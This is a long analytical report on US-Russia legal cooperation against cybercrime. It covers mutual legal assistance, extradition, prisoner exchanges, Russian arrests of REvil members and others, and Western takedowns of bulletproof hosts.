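The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaty with the Russian Federation* (2018) notes. The two countries do have a treaty on mutual legal assistance, which is formal help between states with gathering evidence, freezing assets or seizing equipment for a criminal case. It took effect on 31 January 2002, according to the U.S. government's *Mutual Legal Assistance*.

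Under the treaty, the US Department of Justice sends its requests to the Russian Prosecutor General's Office, which must carry them out promptly or pass them to the right agency. Russia's help can include questioning witnesses, supplying records, locating people, and searching for and seizing items. Both countries must also help each other find and seize the "instrumentalities" of crime, a term that could cover a server used in an attack. The State Department summarizes each article in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000).

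Russia has to help only when the conduct is a crime in both Russia and the United States, though it may choose to help in other cases. It may also refuse a request that would harm its "security or other essential interests". The two governments agreed in diplomatic notes that this wording covers what the United States would call political offences. Before refusing, the Prosecutor General's Office must discuss whether it could help under certain conditions, and if it still refuses, it must give reasons.

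The security exception is most useful to Russia in the cases where foreign investigators most want help. If an intelligence service is working with a hacker, searching the hacker's computers could expose the service's operations, so Russia can plausibly say that the search would harm its security. The requesting country has no court in which to challenge that judgement.

A request also reveals what the investigators know. Under the treaty, the receiving state must try to keep a request secret if asked, and must warn the sender if it can't. US investigators have reason to doubt this protection, because the FSB apparently tipped off Roman Seleznev, the payment-card thief.

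### The dispute over unanswered requests

Russia says the United States is the side that doesn't cooperate. At a press conference in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Putin said Russia had received ten American requests about cyberattacks in 2020 and two more in 2021, and had answered all of them fully. He said Russia had sent the Americans 45 requests in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021, and had not received a single reply.

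The Foreign Ministry has also complained about arrests in other countries. After US agents took Seleznev from the Maldives in 2014, the ministry called the operation a kidnapping and accused the US of ignoring the 1999 treaty.

The Americans have made much the same complaints about Russia since the days of the Russian Business Network, and they can name suspects who stayed free, such as the Yahoo hacker Alexsey Belan.

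Putin's figures don't settle the argument, because outsiders haven't seen the requests or the replies. They cannot tell whether a "full" answer contained the evidence the Americans wanted or only a statement that Russia had found nothing. The Russian requests may also have been numerous but weak. Criminals everywhere rent American servers, so an attack from an American address need not involve an American, and a list of such addresses isn't enough for a criminal case. The Americans may have made few requests because they had little to ask, or because they had stopped expecting useful answers and didn't want to reveal their investigations.

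Putin has also offered help when it was very unlikely to lead to a trial. In July 2018 the US special counsel Robert Mueller charged twelve Russian intelligence officers over interference in the 2016 election. Putin said Russia could assist under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service. Article 61 would still have prevented Russia from handing over any of them, and the security exception would have let it withhold almost anything about their work.

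### The Budapest Convention and its UN rival

The main international treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature in 2001. Russia belonged to the Council until 2022 but never joined the convention. It objects chiefly to Article 32(b), which it regards as a violation of sovereignty. The article lets investigators in one treaty member obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees to disclose it.

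The power is narrower than the objection suggests. It applies only between countries that have joined the convention, and it requires voluntary consent, which a ransomware operator is unlikely to give. But Russia did have some reason to worry about foreign police searching computers on its territory. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from machines in Russia. The FSB later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Article 32(b) would not have authorised that search, because the hackers had not agreed to it.

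The convention would also have required Russia, when it refused to extradite someone because of their nationality, to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asked and to report the outcome. Russia may have found this obligation inconvenient.

Russia promoted a United Nations treaty as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The final text has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32(b). Members would have to ask each other for stored data, and a member could refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security. But the two treaties have similar rules on nationality. If Russia became a party to the UN treaty and refused to extradite a citizen, another party could require it to send the case to Russian prosecutors "without undue delay", though those prosecutors would still decide whether the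 evidence justified a trial.

Russia was among the 72 signatories when the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there and cannot use the convention to make demands of Russia unless it joins. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and at the end of 2025 it was far short of that number. Human rights groups opposed it because it lets governments request data about many offences unrelated to hacking, as long as the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

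### Arrest abroad

Russia does not extradite its citizens, so other countries wait for them to travel. A US prosecutor can charge a suspect in secret, ask friendly governments to watch for the suspect's passport, and request extradition from the country that makes the arrest. The U.S. Department of Justice has made public its charges against three Russians over the bulletproof host Media Land, so the accused know to avoid countries that could extradite them.

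Such arrests were common until about 2021 and have been rarer since, according to *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, an article by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. They have picked up slightly. The United States extradited three Russian suspects from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026).

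It can take years for a suspect to reach the United States. Searzhudin Aktulayev, the suspect arrested in Cyprus, allegedly belonged to a group that used about 255 fake accounts on a website for freelance workers to send malicious files to some 80,000 people in 2016 and 2017. He was arrested in May 2025 and reached the United States in August 2026, about nine years after the alleged crimes.

### Denis Obrezko in Thailand

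The arrest of Denis Obrezko, a Russian programmer, shows how much investigators can do without Russian help. US prosecutors accuse him of obtaining a server and a domain name for Void Blizzard, a group that stole emails from companies and governments. The FBI has confirmed break-ins at eleven American companies and believes there were many more. In 2024 the group also broke into a Dutch police employee's email account and gained access to contact details, possibly for the whole force of 64,000.

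The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint* (2026) explains how the agency identified a suspect. The hackers used stolen session tokens, which are data that let someone into an account without logging in again. They connected through an American proxy service so that their traffic seemed to come from the victim's region. A court allowed the FBI to record the service's connection data, but not the contents of messages.

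On 13 March 2025 one of the hackers apparently forgot to disconnect from the proxy. While targeting two victims, this person browsed Reddit and opened pages on the group's private network. Those visits gave the FBI the network's domain name. Records from a company that issues security certificates connected the domain to a rented virtual server, whose owner had paid in cryptocurrency. The FBI traced one payment back through two cryptocurrency addresses to two invoices, one for the domain.

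Someone had viewed the other invoice from a Russian internet provider's IP address, without using a proxy. The same IP address had connected about 1,283 times to an online account registered with a Gmail address. That Gmail account had the same recovery phone number as another Gmail account in Obrezko's name.

Nearly all the useful records came from companies outside Russia. The exception was the identity of the Russian provider's customer, which the agent thought the provider probably had. The affidavit contains no sign that the FBI asked for it. The agent relied partly on a leaked Russian government database, which connects the phone number to a Denis Obrezko born on 19 May 1990. His PayPal account gives 17 May. The discrepancy is small, and the other accounts support the identification, but the provider's records would have been better evidence. The affidavit only had to show probable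 cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial.

Obrezko arrived in Thailand on 31 October 2025. Thai police arrested him in Phuket on 6 November after an FBI tip, with FBI officials present, and seized laptops, phones and digital wallets from his hotel, according to Kansas Public Radio's *Russian hacking suspect wanted by the FBI arrested on Thai resort island* (2025) and RFE/RL. He first appeared in court in Boston on 9 June 2026. He has pleaded not guilty. RFE/RL reports that he could receive up to ten years in prison.

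According to court filings quoted by RFE/RL, Obrezko worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017 and later became deputy director of a company that spied for the Russian government. Any protection these connections gave him in Russia did not stop Thailand from extraditing him. Bart van den Berg, an analyst at the Dutch National Cyber Security Center at the time of the police hack, suggested that Obrezko might have overestimated his protection.

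Russia's Foreign Ministry responded three days after the Boston hearing by warning citizens to avoid Thailand, including its airports, if they had "even the slightest reason" to expect US charges, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. The ministry accused Washington of conducting a "hunt" for Russians there. More than 1.8 million Russians take holidays in Thailand each year, so a hacker who takes the advice gives up a popular destination but can keep working from Russia.

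### Russia's rival requests

Article 61 also promises citizens protection abroad. When another country arrests a Russian at the request of the United States, Russia often tries to bring the suspect home, for example by filing its own extradition request. The country holding the suspect then has to choose between the two requests. If it sends the suspect to Russia, which cannot extradite its citizens, the American case stalls.

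A competing Russian extradition request succeeded in the case of Nikita Kislitsin, an executive at a Russian cybersecurity company. Kazakhstan detained him in June 2023 at the request of the United States, which accused him of buying illegally obtained personal data. Russia then requested his extradition too, on suspicion of extortion and illegal access to information. That December, Russian prosecutors said that Kazakhstan would send him to Moscow, according to RFE/RL. Russia had also reportedly urged Kazakhstan not to rush to send him to the United States, which suggests that Russia was at least partly trying to keep him out of an American court, though its charges may have been genuine.

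Russia tried to recover Obrezko as well. Its diplomats visited him in detention and asked for his return, and in early 2026 Moscow put him on an international wanted list, as Daryna Antoniuk reported for The Record in *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges over cyberespionage campaign*. Thailand sent him to Boston anyway, though it does extradite people to Russia in other cases. For example, the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation (2025) announced that Thailand was handing over a man accused of taking part in a beating at a fitness club in Krasnoyarsk.

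What happens to a suspect arrested abroad depends a good deal on which country makes the arrest. Kazakhstan is a neighbour and close partner of Russia, while Thailand has an extradition treaty with the United States. Suspects who understand this can still travel, but they have to choose destinations carefully.

### Prisoner exchanges

Even a convicted hacker may not serve the full sentence. In August 2024 Russia and several Western countries carried out a large prisoner exchange that sent home two men convicted of computer crimes in the United States, Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin. Seleznev had served about ten years of a 27-year sentence. Klyushin, a businessman with Kremlin connections, had traded shares using company announcements stolen before publication. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021 and a US court sentenced him to nine years, but he was home less than three and a half years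 after his arrest.

In February 2025 the United States released Alexander Vinnik in exchange for Marc Fogel, an American teacher imprisoned in Russia. Vinnik had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy involving BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange that handled ransomware proceeds, and was awaiting sentencing.

The country that trades a suspect to Russia need not be the one that brought the charges. In January 2026, France sent Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, to Russia in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom Russia had imprisoned. French police had arrested Kasatkin at the request of the United States, which accused him of negotiating ransoms for a ransomware group. He denied the accusation, and no American court ever heard the case.

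The threat of prison deters hackers less when arrest is unlikely or the time served is short. Arrest is already unlikely for hackers who stay in Russia, and prisoner exchanges shorten the time that those who are caught can expect to serve. Exchanges also give Russia a reason to arrest foreigners it can trade. Recorded Future argues that the swaps show that valuable cybercriminals serve as political assets. If so, exchanges mainly benefit people the state wants back, who then have another reason to stay useful to it.

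Most hackers cannot count on being traded. Czech police arrested Yevgeny Nikulin in October 2016 for hacking LinkedIn. He received a seven-year sentence in the United States and went home only in 2023, after serving nearly all of it. There have also been too few exchanges to show whether anyone committed a crime expecting to be traded. It is reasonable to infer from the incentives that exchanges weaken deterrence, but nobody has measured the effect.

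### What the law allows Russia to do about a server

Article 61 protects people from extradition, but it does not prevent Russian police from seizing a server, or a data centre from disconnecting one, even if the owner is a Russian citizen who will never appear in a foreign court.

Russian law allows equipment to be sent abroad. Under Article 468 of the Criminal Procedure Code, Russia may hand over the instruments of a crime along with an extradited person. It may also do so when the extradition cannot go ahead because the person has died or "on account of any other reasons". It is unclear whether those reasons include Russian citizenship. The legal assistance treaty is a more obvious route, because it covers search and seizure without requiring anyone's extradition.

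Russia would also give up less by switching off a server than by surrendering its owner. It would not have to send a citizen to a foreign prison or risk that person telling American investigators about its intelligence services. It could disconnect the machine and keep the disks, which would end the attack without giving the other government any evidence. If Russia refused to do even that, it could cite the treaty's exception for security and essential interests, but it could not cite its constitution.

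Speed is a separate problem because the treaty sets no deadline in hours or days for acting on an emergency request. A government can make such a request in another form and confirm it in writing within ten days, and the receiving state must then act "promptly".

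## When has Russia arrested its own cybercriminals, and why then?

Russia made its best-known arrests of ransomware suspects in January 2022, six months after the American president asked for action. The suspects allegedly belonged to the REvil group, and Russian courts eventually convicted eight of them, mainly of payment offences. Since 2024 Russia has also detained money launderers, the alleged administrator of a forum for stolen data, and Alexander Volosovik, the owner of the bulletproof host Media Land. Western governments had usually acted against the same people or services first, but that doesn't prove their actions caused the arrests.

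Russian and American police once worked together more closely. In July 1994, FBI director Louis Freeh signed an agreement in Moscow with Russia's interior minister that set up a channel for joint investigations, mainly into organised crime. In Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, says this cooperation faded because Russia became less interested in helping and the Americans began asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence.

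### REvil and the American request

REvil ran a ransomware-as-a-service business and named its victims on a site called the Happy Blog. Many experts consider it a continuation of GandCrab, whose operators boasted of stealing more than $2 billion before shutting down in 2019. IBM researchers calculated that REvil earned more than $120 million in 2020, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022).

Two attacks in 2021 drew the White House's attention. In May, hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, causing shortages and price rises. KrebsOnSecurity attributes the attack to REvil associates working with another ransomware group, DarkSide. Over the Fourth of July weekend, REvil attacked Kaseya, whose software lets companies manage other firms' computers remotely. By compromising Kaseya's servers, the hackers could also reach its customers' clients. DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests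 of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reports that they hit more than 1,000 businesses, and CoinDesk's Ligon (2022) reports that they demanded $70 million.

Between the two attacks, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva. Cybersecurity was one of the main subjects, according to AFP's report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Says Dismantles REvil Hacker Group at U.S. Request* (2022). The same year as the meeting, the two governments also created a working group on cybercrime under Russia's Security Council and the US National Security Council. Oleg Khramov, the Security Council official who led the Russian side, credits this cooperation with eliminating REvil in TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*.

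On 9 July, a week after the Kaseya attack, Biden urged Putin to act against ransomware groups in Russia. Four days later all of REvil's known websites went offline, and Morris reported in *REvil ransomware websites go offline, and no one is sure exactly why* (2021) that nobody outside the group was sure why. Three private experts and a former US official told Reuters that several countries hacked REvil in October and forced it offline. The blogger Dissent excerpted the Reuters story in *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021). In November, Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced the arrest of seven affiliates.

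REvil was therefore badly damaged before Russia arrested anyone. Its suspected members in Russia were still valuable to American prosecutors, but arresting them no longer meant giving up a working ransomware operation.

### The raids of 14 January 2022

The FSB and the Interior Ministry searched 25 addresses in and around Moscow and St Petersburg and in Lipetsk, and detained 14 people. They seized 426 million roubles (about $5.5 million), $600,000, €500,000, computers, cryptocurrency wallets and 20 luxury cars. The FSB said it had acted on an American request, which included information about the leader of REvil and his part in encrypting foreign companies' data for ransom. It said it had identified all the group's members and that the group had "ceased to exist", according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*.

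These claims were too strong. Western governments had already taken REvil offline. Two months earlier, the US attorney general had accused Yevgeny Polyanin, a Russian, of collecting about $13 million from victims, but Polyanin was not among the eight people Russia later tried. In April 2026 German police were still naming suspected leaders of GandCrab and REvil. According to DW, a senior American official said one of the men arrested in January was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. None of the eight was charged over that attack.

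The raids came while Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine's border. Alperovitch called the raids "ransomware diplomacy", meaning an offer to keep helping with investigations if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. According to Ligon, a White House official told reporters that the US did not consider the arrests related to Ukraine. The official had a reason to deny a link, since it would have made the arrests look like part of a bargain.

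Both accounts could be partly right. The American request dated from 2021, so the investigation probably began for reasons unrelated to the troop build-up. Whoever in Moscow chose the day of the raids and decided to publicise them might still have had Ukraine in mind, but the dates alone cannot show whether they did.

### After the invasion

The working group stopped meeting when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Khramov said that the White House had notified Russia it was withdrawing and closing the channel. He added that after the REvil arrests Russia had proposed joint measures to protect both countries' critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. If so, Moscow hoped the cooperation would bring broader benefits than a few convictions. A US National Security Council spokesperson said only that the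 group had not met since the start of "Russia's brutal war on Ukraine."

Russian officials then blamed the Americans for the weakness of the case. Sergei Lebedev, a deputy interior minister, complained in April that foreign partners were in no hurry to supply the necessary information. By late May, prosecutors had only enough evidence to accuse the suspects of using stolen card details from "two Mexicans living in the United States", according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports*. One defence lawyer suggested the men should go free and help the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers.

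Oleg Shakirov, an independent cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that the complaint about missing evidence might look like an excuse but was not surprising, since REvil's victims were abroad. He added that the suspects were still in custody.

The end of cooperation with Washington cannot explain the original charge, however. On the day of the raids, six weeks before the invasion, the FSB announced that the men faced charges under Article 187 of the Criminal Code, which covers the unlawful circulation of means of payment. Yet the FSB's own statement described ransomware attacks. The break with Washington may explain why prosecutors never added charges for those attacks, although they had evidence of their own, including the suspects' computers and cryptocurrency wallets.

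Even without the working group, Russia could have formally requested evidence under the legal assistance treaty, which remained in force, though after the invasion it had little reason to expect an answer. Khramov himself named the treaty as a basis for renewed cooperation in Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

### The REvil verdicts

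Police finished their investigation in early 2023. All eight defendants faced 24 counts of making and selling counterfeit payment cards, according to a translated report from the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Dissent posted in *The FBI tried in vain* (2023). The alleged leader, Daniil Puzyrevsky, also faced a malware charge because experts had judged one program on the seized laptops malicious.

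The case had almost no connection to the attacks that prompted it. Investigators named two women as the victims of card theft but never found them, according to Red Hot Cyber's *REvil* (2025), which draws on Russian media. They could not establish where the seized cash came from, and their experts did not try to value the cryptocurrency. The investigators also found no crimes committed in Russia.

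In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men, according to Truță's *Long Sentences for Four Russian Nationals Linked to REvil Ransomware* (2024). Artem Zayets received four and a half years, Alexei Malozemov five, Ruslan Khansvyarov five and a half, and Puzyrevsky six. Prosecutors had asked for six and a half years for Puzyrevsky, SC Media reported in *Russia recommends prison sentence for REvil hackers*.

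Another court in the city convicted the remaining four, Andrei Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotaev, in June 2025. It sentenced each to five years and released them the same day. The judge also ordered the confiscation of two BMWs, 51.8 million roubles and $497,000 from Bessonov, and a Mercedes from Korotaev, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

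The men were released because Russian law counts a day in pre-trial detention as a day and a half in a penal colony. They had been in custody for a little over 41 months, which counted as about 62 months, slightly more than their five-year terms. Because they served that time, Recorded Future, which describes the REvil sentences as suspended, is wrong to compare them with the suspended sentences in an earlier case over the American payment company RBS WorldPay. Still, 41 months is a short time for people whom the FSB had linked to attacks on major American companies, and Russia never publicly tested the ransomware allegations in court.

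### Cryptex, UAPS and other arrests in 2024

Russia acted much faster in a money-laundering case. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized equipment and cryptocurrency from the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex, the payment system UAPS, and a third service, PM2BTC. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Cryptex and Sergei Ivanov, the Russian who allegedly ran all three. The US government says the services laundered more than $1 billion.

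About a week later, on 2 October, Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that investigates serious crimes, announced its own case against Cryptex and UAPS. It reported nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of roubles worth $16 million, along with vehicles and property. In December Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention, and two other suspects were under house arrest.

The speed suggests earlier surveillance, and Recorded Future infers that Moscow held the case back until foreign pressure made it useful. But investigators already building a case would have had another reason to hurry once the Western seizure became public, because suspects could flee, move their money or destroy records.

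Some arrests that year involved people more closely linked to ransomware. In May 2024 German police put Fyodor Andreev, an alleged member of Trickbot, on their wanted list, and Russian media reported his arrest in July. Russia arrested Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware suspect known as Wazawaka, in November. Recorded Future's timeline does not give either man's charge or sentence, or connect Matveev's arrest with Operation Endgame. Matveev's case shows that Russia sometimes arrests well-known ransomware suspects, but it offers little evidence of why.

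### LeakBase

LeakBase was a subscription forum where members bought stolen passwords and personal records. It opened in 2021 and banned the sale of data about Russia, according to Europol's account in The Record. In March 2026 police in several countries took about 100 enforcement actions, including measures against 37 of the most active users. They seized the forum's domain on 4 March, according to the Europol statement in Red Sky Alliance's *Russia Owner of LeakBase Arrested*. They also shut down servers in countries including the Netherlands and Malaysia.

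Days later, LeakBase was back at a new address, protected by DDoS-Guard, a Russian company that The Hacker News (2026) describes as a bulletproof host. Later that month, Russian police arrested the forum's alleged administrator, a 33-year-old resident of Taganrog in southern Russia, according to a Cyber Daily report citing the state news agency TASS. Visitors to the new address then found a notice from Russia's Interior Ministry that its officers had taken over the site.

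It was unclear at first whether Russia had coordinated with the Western police, but it may not have needed to. After the takedown, the investigation companies KELA and TriTrace linked the administrator's alias to a 33-year-old from Taganrog. Their reports gave the local police a good lead if they did not already know who ran LeakBase.

### Media Land and Alexander Volosovik

Volosovik, who uses the alias yalishanda, had been in business for years before he had trouble in Russia. Media Land dates from 2015 and has an office in a semi-industrial part of St Petersburg, according to KRDO, an American broadcaster. Intel 471 has known his real name since 2017, and US officials began investigating him and two associates in 2019, CyberScoop reported. If a private company could identify him, the Russian police presumably could have too.

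On 19 November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on the business. The American sanctions covered Volosovik and two associates, Kirill Zatolokin and Yulia Pankova, as well as Media Land, its sister company ML Cloud and two subsidiaries. According to Intel 471, the companies had supported the LockBit, Black Basta, BlackSuit and Play ransomware. Britain's National Crime Agency said that Volosovik had enabled crimes against British and other victims for almost a decade.

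The first public sign of Russian action was a customer's complaint on the criminal forum Exploit in late April 2026 that Volosovik's fast-flux service had been down for several days. The forum later banned him. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, about an appeal against a Moscow district court's decision to put him under house arrest. The criminal case was about illegal circulation of payment instruments and related fraud, much like the charges against the REvil defendants. As Intel 471 describes it, the case did not involve hosting ransomware.

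The European Union followed with sanctions on Volosovik, Media Land and ML Cloud on 13 July. The next day US prosecutors unsealed an indictment from December 2024 against the three Russians and the two companies. They allege that criminals using the companies' services targeted 42 victims in 21 states, including banks, schools and hospitals, and caused losses of more than $62 million. They also say that Media Land had equipment in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States as well as Russia.

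These measures cannot have caused the house arrest, because they came after it. The indictment was earlier but secret. Of the public Western actions, only the November sanctions could have prompted the Russian case, though something else could have done so in the five months between them.

The State Department also offered up to $10 million for information about the defendants' associates with links to a foreign government, or about a foreign government's use of the companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. The offer suggests that American officials suspect state ties and want better evidence. In the same announcement, a senior prosecutor said the defendants had operated from an "overseas haven" and did not mention the house arrest.

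### What happened to the service

In June, Intel 471 rechecked the 2,240 customer domains it had mapped in April, before the outage, to see whether Volosovik's customers had lost their hosting. It found that 1,439 of the domains were still active, and that 1,156 of those still led to infrastructure it had previously tied to Volosovik. Those 1,156 were 80% of the active domains and 52% of the original list.

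Intel 471's report at one point gives the 80% figure as the share of Volosovik's infrastructure and customer domains that "remained operational". This overstates how much survived, because the figure excludes 801 domains that were no longer active. The remaining 283 domains had moved to other infrastructure, some of which may also have been Volosovik's, unknown to Intel 471. The largest group, 84 domains, had moved to Cloudflare, a large American company.

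It is hard to say how much of the loss the house arrest caused. Every domain on the list was active at the start, so the number could only fall. Criminals also abandon domains regularly, especially phishing domains. A count over two ordinary months would have shown how many usually disappear, but Intel 471 does not give one.

Detaining Volosovik did not shut down the service, since more than a thousand domains still used the same infrastructure about two months after he disappeared. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may have been running it for him, or that services he had already set up kept working on their own. It adds that some customers seemed to leave because they had lost confidence in him rather than because their sites had stopped working.

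Russian police could probably have done more damage to Volosovik's business. Media Land was in St Petersburg, and the largest supplier of his relays, with 29 machines, was a Russian company, Sprinthost.ru. But Intel 471 saw signs that police had acted against Volosovik, not that they had seized his equipment. The police had taken over LeakBase only a month earlier, so they knew how to shut down a criminal service as well as arrest the person behind it. They may have left Media Land running on purpose, or a financial investigator may have had no interest in the servers.

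### Explaining the timing

The table shows what happened before each arrest and how long Russia took to act. The events in the second column did not necessarily cause the arrests.

| Case | Earlier foreign action | Delay | Russian charge and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvil | Biden's appeal to Putin, 9 July 2021 | Six months | Payment offences, plus malware charges for some; eight men sentenced to 4.5 to 6 years, four of them freed at once |
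| Fyodor Andreev (Trickbot) | German wanted notice, May 2024 | Less than two months | Reported arrest; no charge or sentence in Recorded Future's account |
| Cryptex and UAPS | Western seizures and US sanctions, September 2024 | About a week | Criminal case against both services; nearly 100 arrests, with Ivanov in custody that December |
| Mikhail Matveev | No direct link to Operation Endgame | Unclear | Arrest in November 2024; no charge or sentence in Recorded Future's account |
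| LeakBase | Seizure of the forum's domain, 4 March 2026 | Less than a month | Arrest of the alleged administrator; police took over the site |
| Volosovik (Media Land) | US, British and Australian sanctions, 19 November 2025 | About five months at most | Payment offences and fraud; house arrest, with much of the service still running |

Foreign pressure best explains the REvil arrests, because the FSB said it had acted on an American request. But if Russia had arrested the men only to influence Washington, it could have dropped the charges once the invasion of Ukraine had ruined relations. Instead, it kept them in custody for another three years, perhaps because prosecutors are reluctant to abandon a case after announcing the arrests so publicly.

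The main evidence that Western pressure led to the other arrests is that they came after Western actions. This is weak evidence, because Western governments have announced so many seizures, sanctions and charges since May 2024 that almost any Russian arrest would come soon after one of them. Many of their targets stayed free, including Maksim Yakubets of Evil Corp and the suspected Trickbot leader Vitalii Kovalev. Measuring the effect of pressure would require listing every Western action and counting how many led to a Russian arrest, but Recorded Future's timeline lists only the Russian actions.

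Western action can also lead to an arrest without pressuring the Kremlin. It may identify a suspect, as in the LeakBase case, or force Russian police to act before the evidence disappears, as may have happened with Cryptex.

Harm to Russians explains some arrests better than others. In April 2025 Russian police detained the managers of the hosting company Aeza over their alleged role in hosting BlackSprut, a drug market that served Russia. By contrast, investigators found no REvil crimes in Russia, and LeakBase had banned Russian data. Obeying the unwritten rule against harming Russians evidently reduces the risk of arrest but does not remove it. The case against Volosovik includes fraud, so he may have harmed Russians, but Intel 471 does not identify any victims.

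Recorded Future, which describes Russia as a conditional safe haven, attributes these arrests to criminals losing their protection. In October 2025 it predicted that over the next six to twelve months Russia would act against services such as money launderers and politically sensitive hosts, but avoid decisive action against valuable ransomware operators. The LeakBase and Volosovik cases both fell within that period and broadly fit the prediction.

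It was an easy prediction, though, because people who sell services to criminals advertise and have many customers, which makes them easier to catch than the leader of a closed group. The theory can also become circular if the only sign that someone has lost protection is the arrest. The hackers in Perm are a better example, because there is evidence from before their arrest that they were paying an FSB officer. Comparable evidence about Ivanov or Volosovik would make the theory much stronger. Justin Sherman, writing for DFRLab in 2024, warned against treating either the Perm case or the "wildly overhyped" REvil arrests as the start of a crackdown.

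Money is also a plausible motive. Russian authorities seized millions of dollars in the REvil and Cryptex raids, and officials can profit privately from such cases. In January 2025 the state seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former member of the Investigative Committee, in a bribery case tied to the leaders of the Infraud criminal forum. But police in most countries confiscate criminal proceeds, so the seizures do not show that anyone ordered the raids for the money.

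Russian prosecutors may have charged the REvil defendants and Volosovik with payment offences simply because such cases are easier to bring. A ransomware prosecution requires evidence from foreign victims, and a trial could reveal what the intelligence services knew about the group. Police can prove a payment offence largely from what they find on a suspect's own computers. The same charge would suit an honest investigator with no foreign help, an official looking for money to confiscate, or a government that wanted to punish someone without discussing ransomware in court.

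## What have other states achieved without Russia's help?

Other states mostly act without Russia because it arrests its cybercriminals too rarely to be relied on. They can do so because most criminal services depend on carriers, data centres, domain names or payments outside Russia. Network companies, police and finance ministries have all exploited this dependence, usually with effects that lasted weeks or months.

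### Cutting the connection: McColo

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, with a Russian founder. In 2008 it housed command-and-control servers for several of the largest spam botnets, including Srizbi and Rustock. The servers were in California, but the infected computers they controlled sent spam from all over the world.

Brian Krebs, then a reporter at The Washington Post, took researchers' evidence about McColo to its two main upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. The providers disconnected McColo on 11 November 2008, without a court order or a police raid. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, but by late March 2009 Google's spam-filtering service, Postini, was again receiving as much spam as before the disconnection.

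A few days after the disconnection, McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, TeliaSonera. The operators of the Rustock botnet used those hours to point their infected computers at new servers in Russia. Computers in the Srizbi botnet were programmed to calculate a list of new domain names and try those if they lost contact with their server. The security company FireEye worked out the names and registered them first, but stopped because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered the next names on the list and regained control about two weeks after the disconnection.

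Spam fell so much because several botnets depended on one host. Criminals have since spread their servers over many providers, so disconnecting one host is now unlikely to have as large an effect. McColo was also a legally easy target because the host and its main carriers were in the United States. The disconnection also drove Rustock's operators to a country where Americans had much less influence over the next host.

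### Seizing machines: the Stark servers

Stark Industries Solutions appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and soon became a leading source of cyberattacks and disinformation linked to the Kremlin, according to KrebsOnSecurity. In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark and its owners, the Neculiti brothers.

The brothers had about 12 days' warning, because Moldovan and EU media reported that they would be on the list. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that they moved much of Stark's address space to a new company in Moldova, PQ Hosting Plus, which reused a phone number from their existing firm, PQ Hosting. On 24 June the business became the.hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans. Recorded Future (2025) concluded that Stark had stayed available under these new legal and network identities despite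 the sanctions.

However, the move gave the Dutch police someone to arrest. In May 2026, a year after the sanctions, they detained the co-owners of two related hosting companies that had taken over Stark's infrastructure, and seized 800 servers. The servers had kept running for most of the year in between. KrebsOnSecurity had written about the two men's role in 2025, so the police had a public lead months before they acted.

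The number of servers is a poor guide to how much harm the seizure prevented, because a customer with a backup can rent a replacement the same week. Neither KrebsOnSecurity nor *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports how many of the customers found new hosting. Martin places the seizure in a series of similar actions and notes that their long-term effect is in doubt. One reason for doubt is Intel 471's finding that customers moved to newer hosts run by former resellers.

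### Seizing a name: Virtualine

On 27 October 2026 the FBI announced that it had seized virtualine.net, the website of a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. Police in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain helped with the investigation, as did Lumen, an American network company, and OverRIPE, a group of independent researchers, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

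Authorities seize a domain by having its entry in the domain name system changed so that visitors see a police notice. The server keeps running. An American court can order the seizure of any name ending in .com or .net, even if the server is in Russia, because an American company runs both registries.

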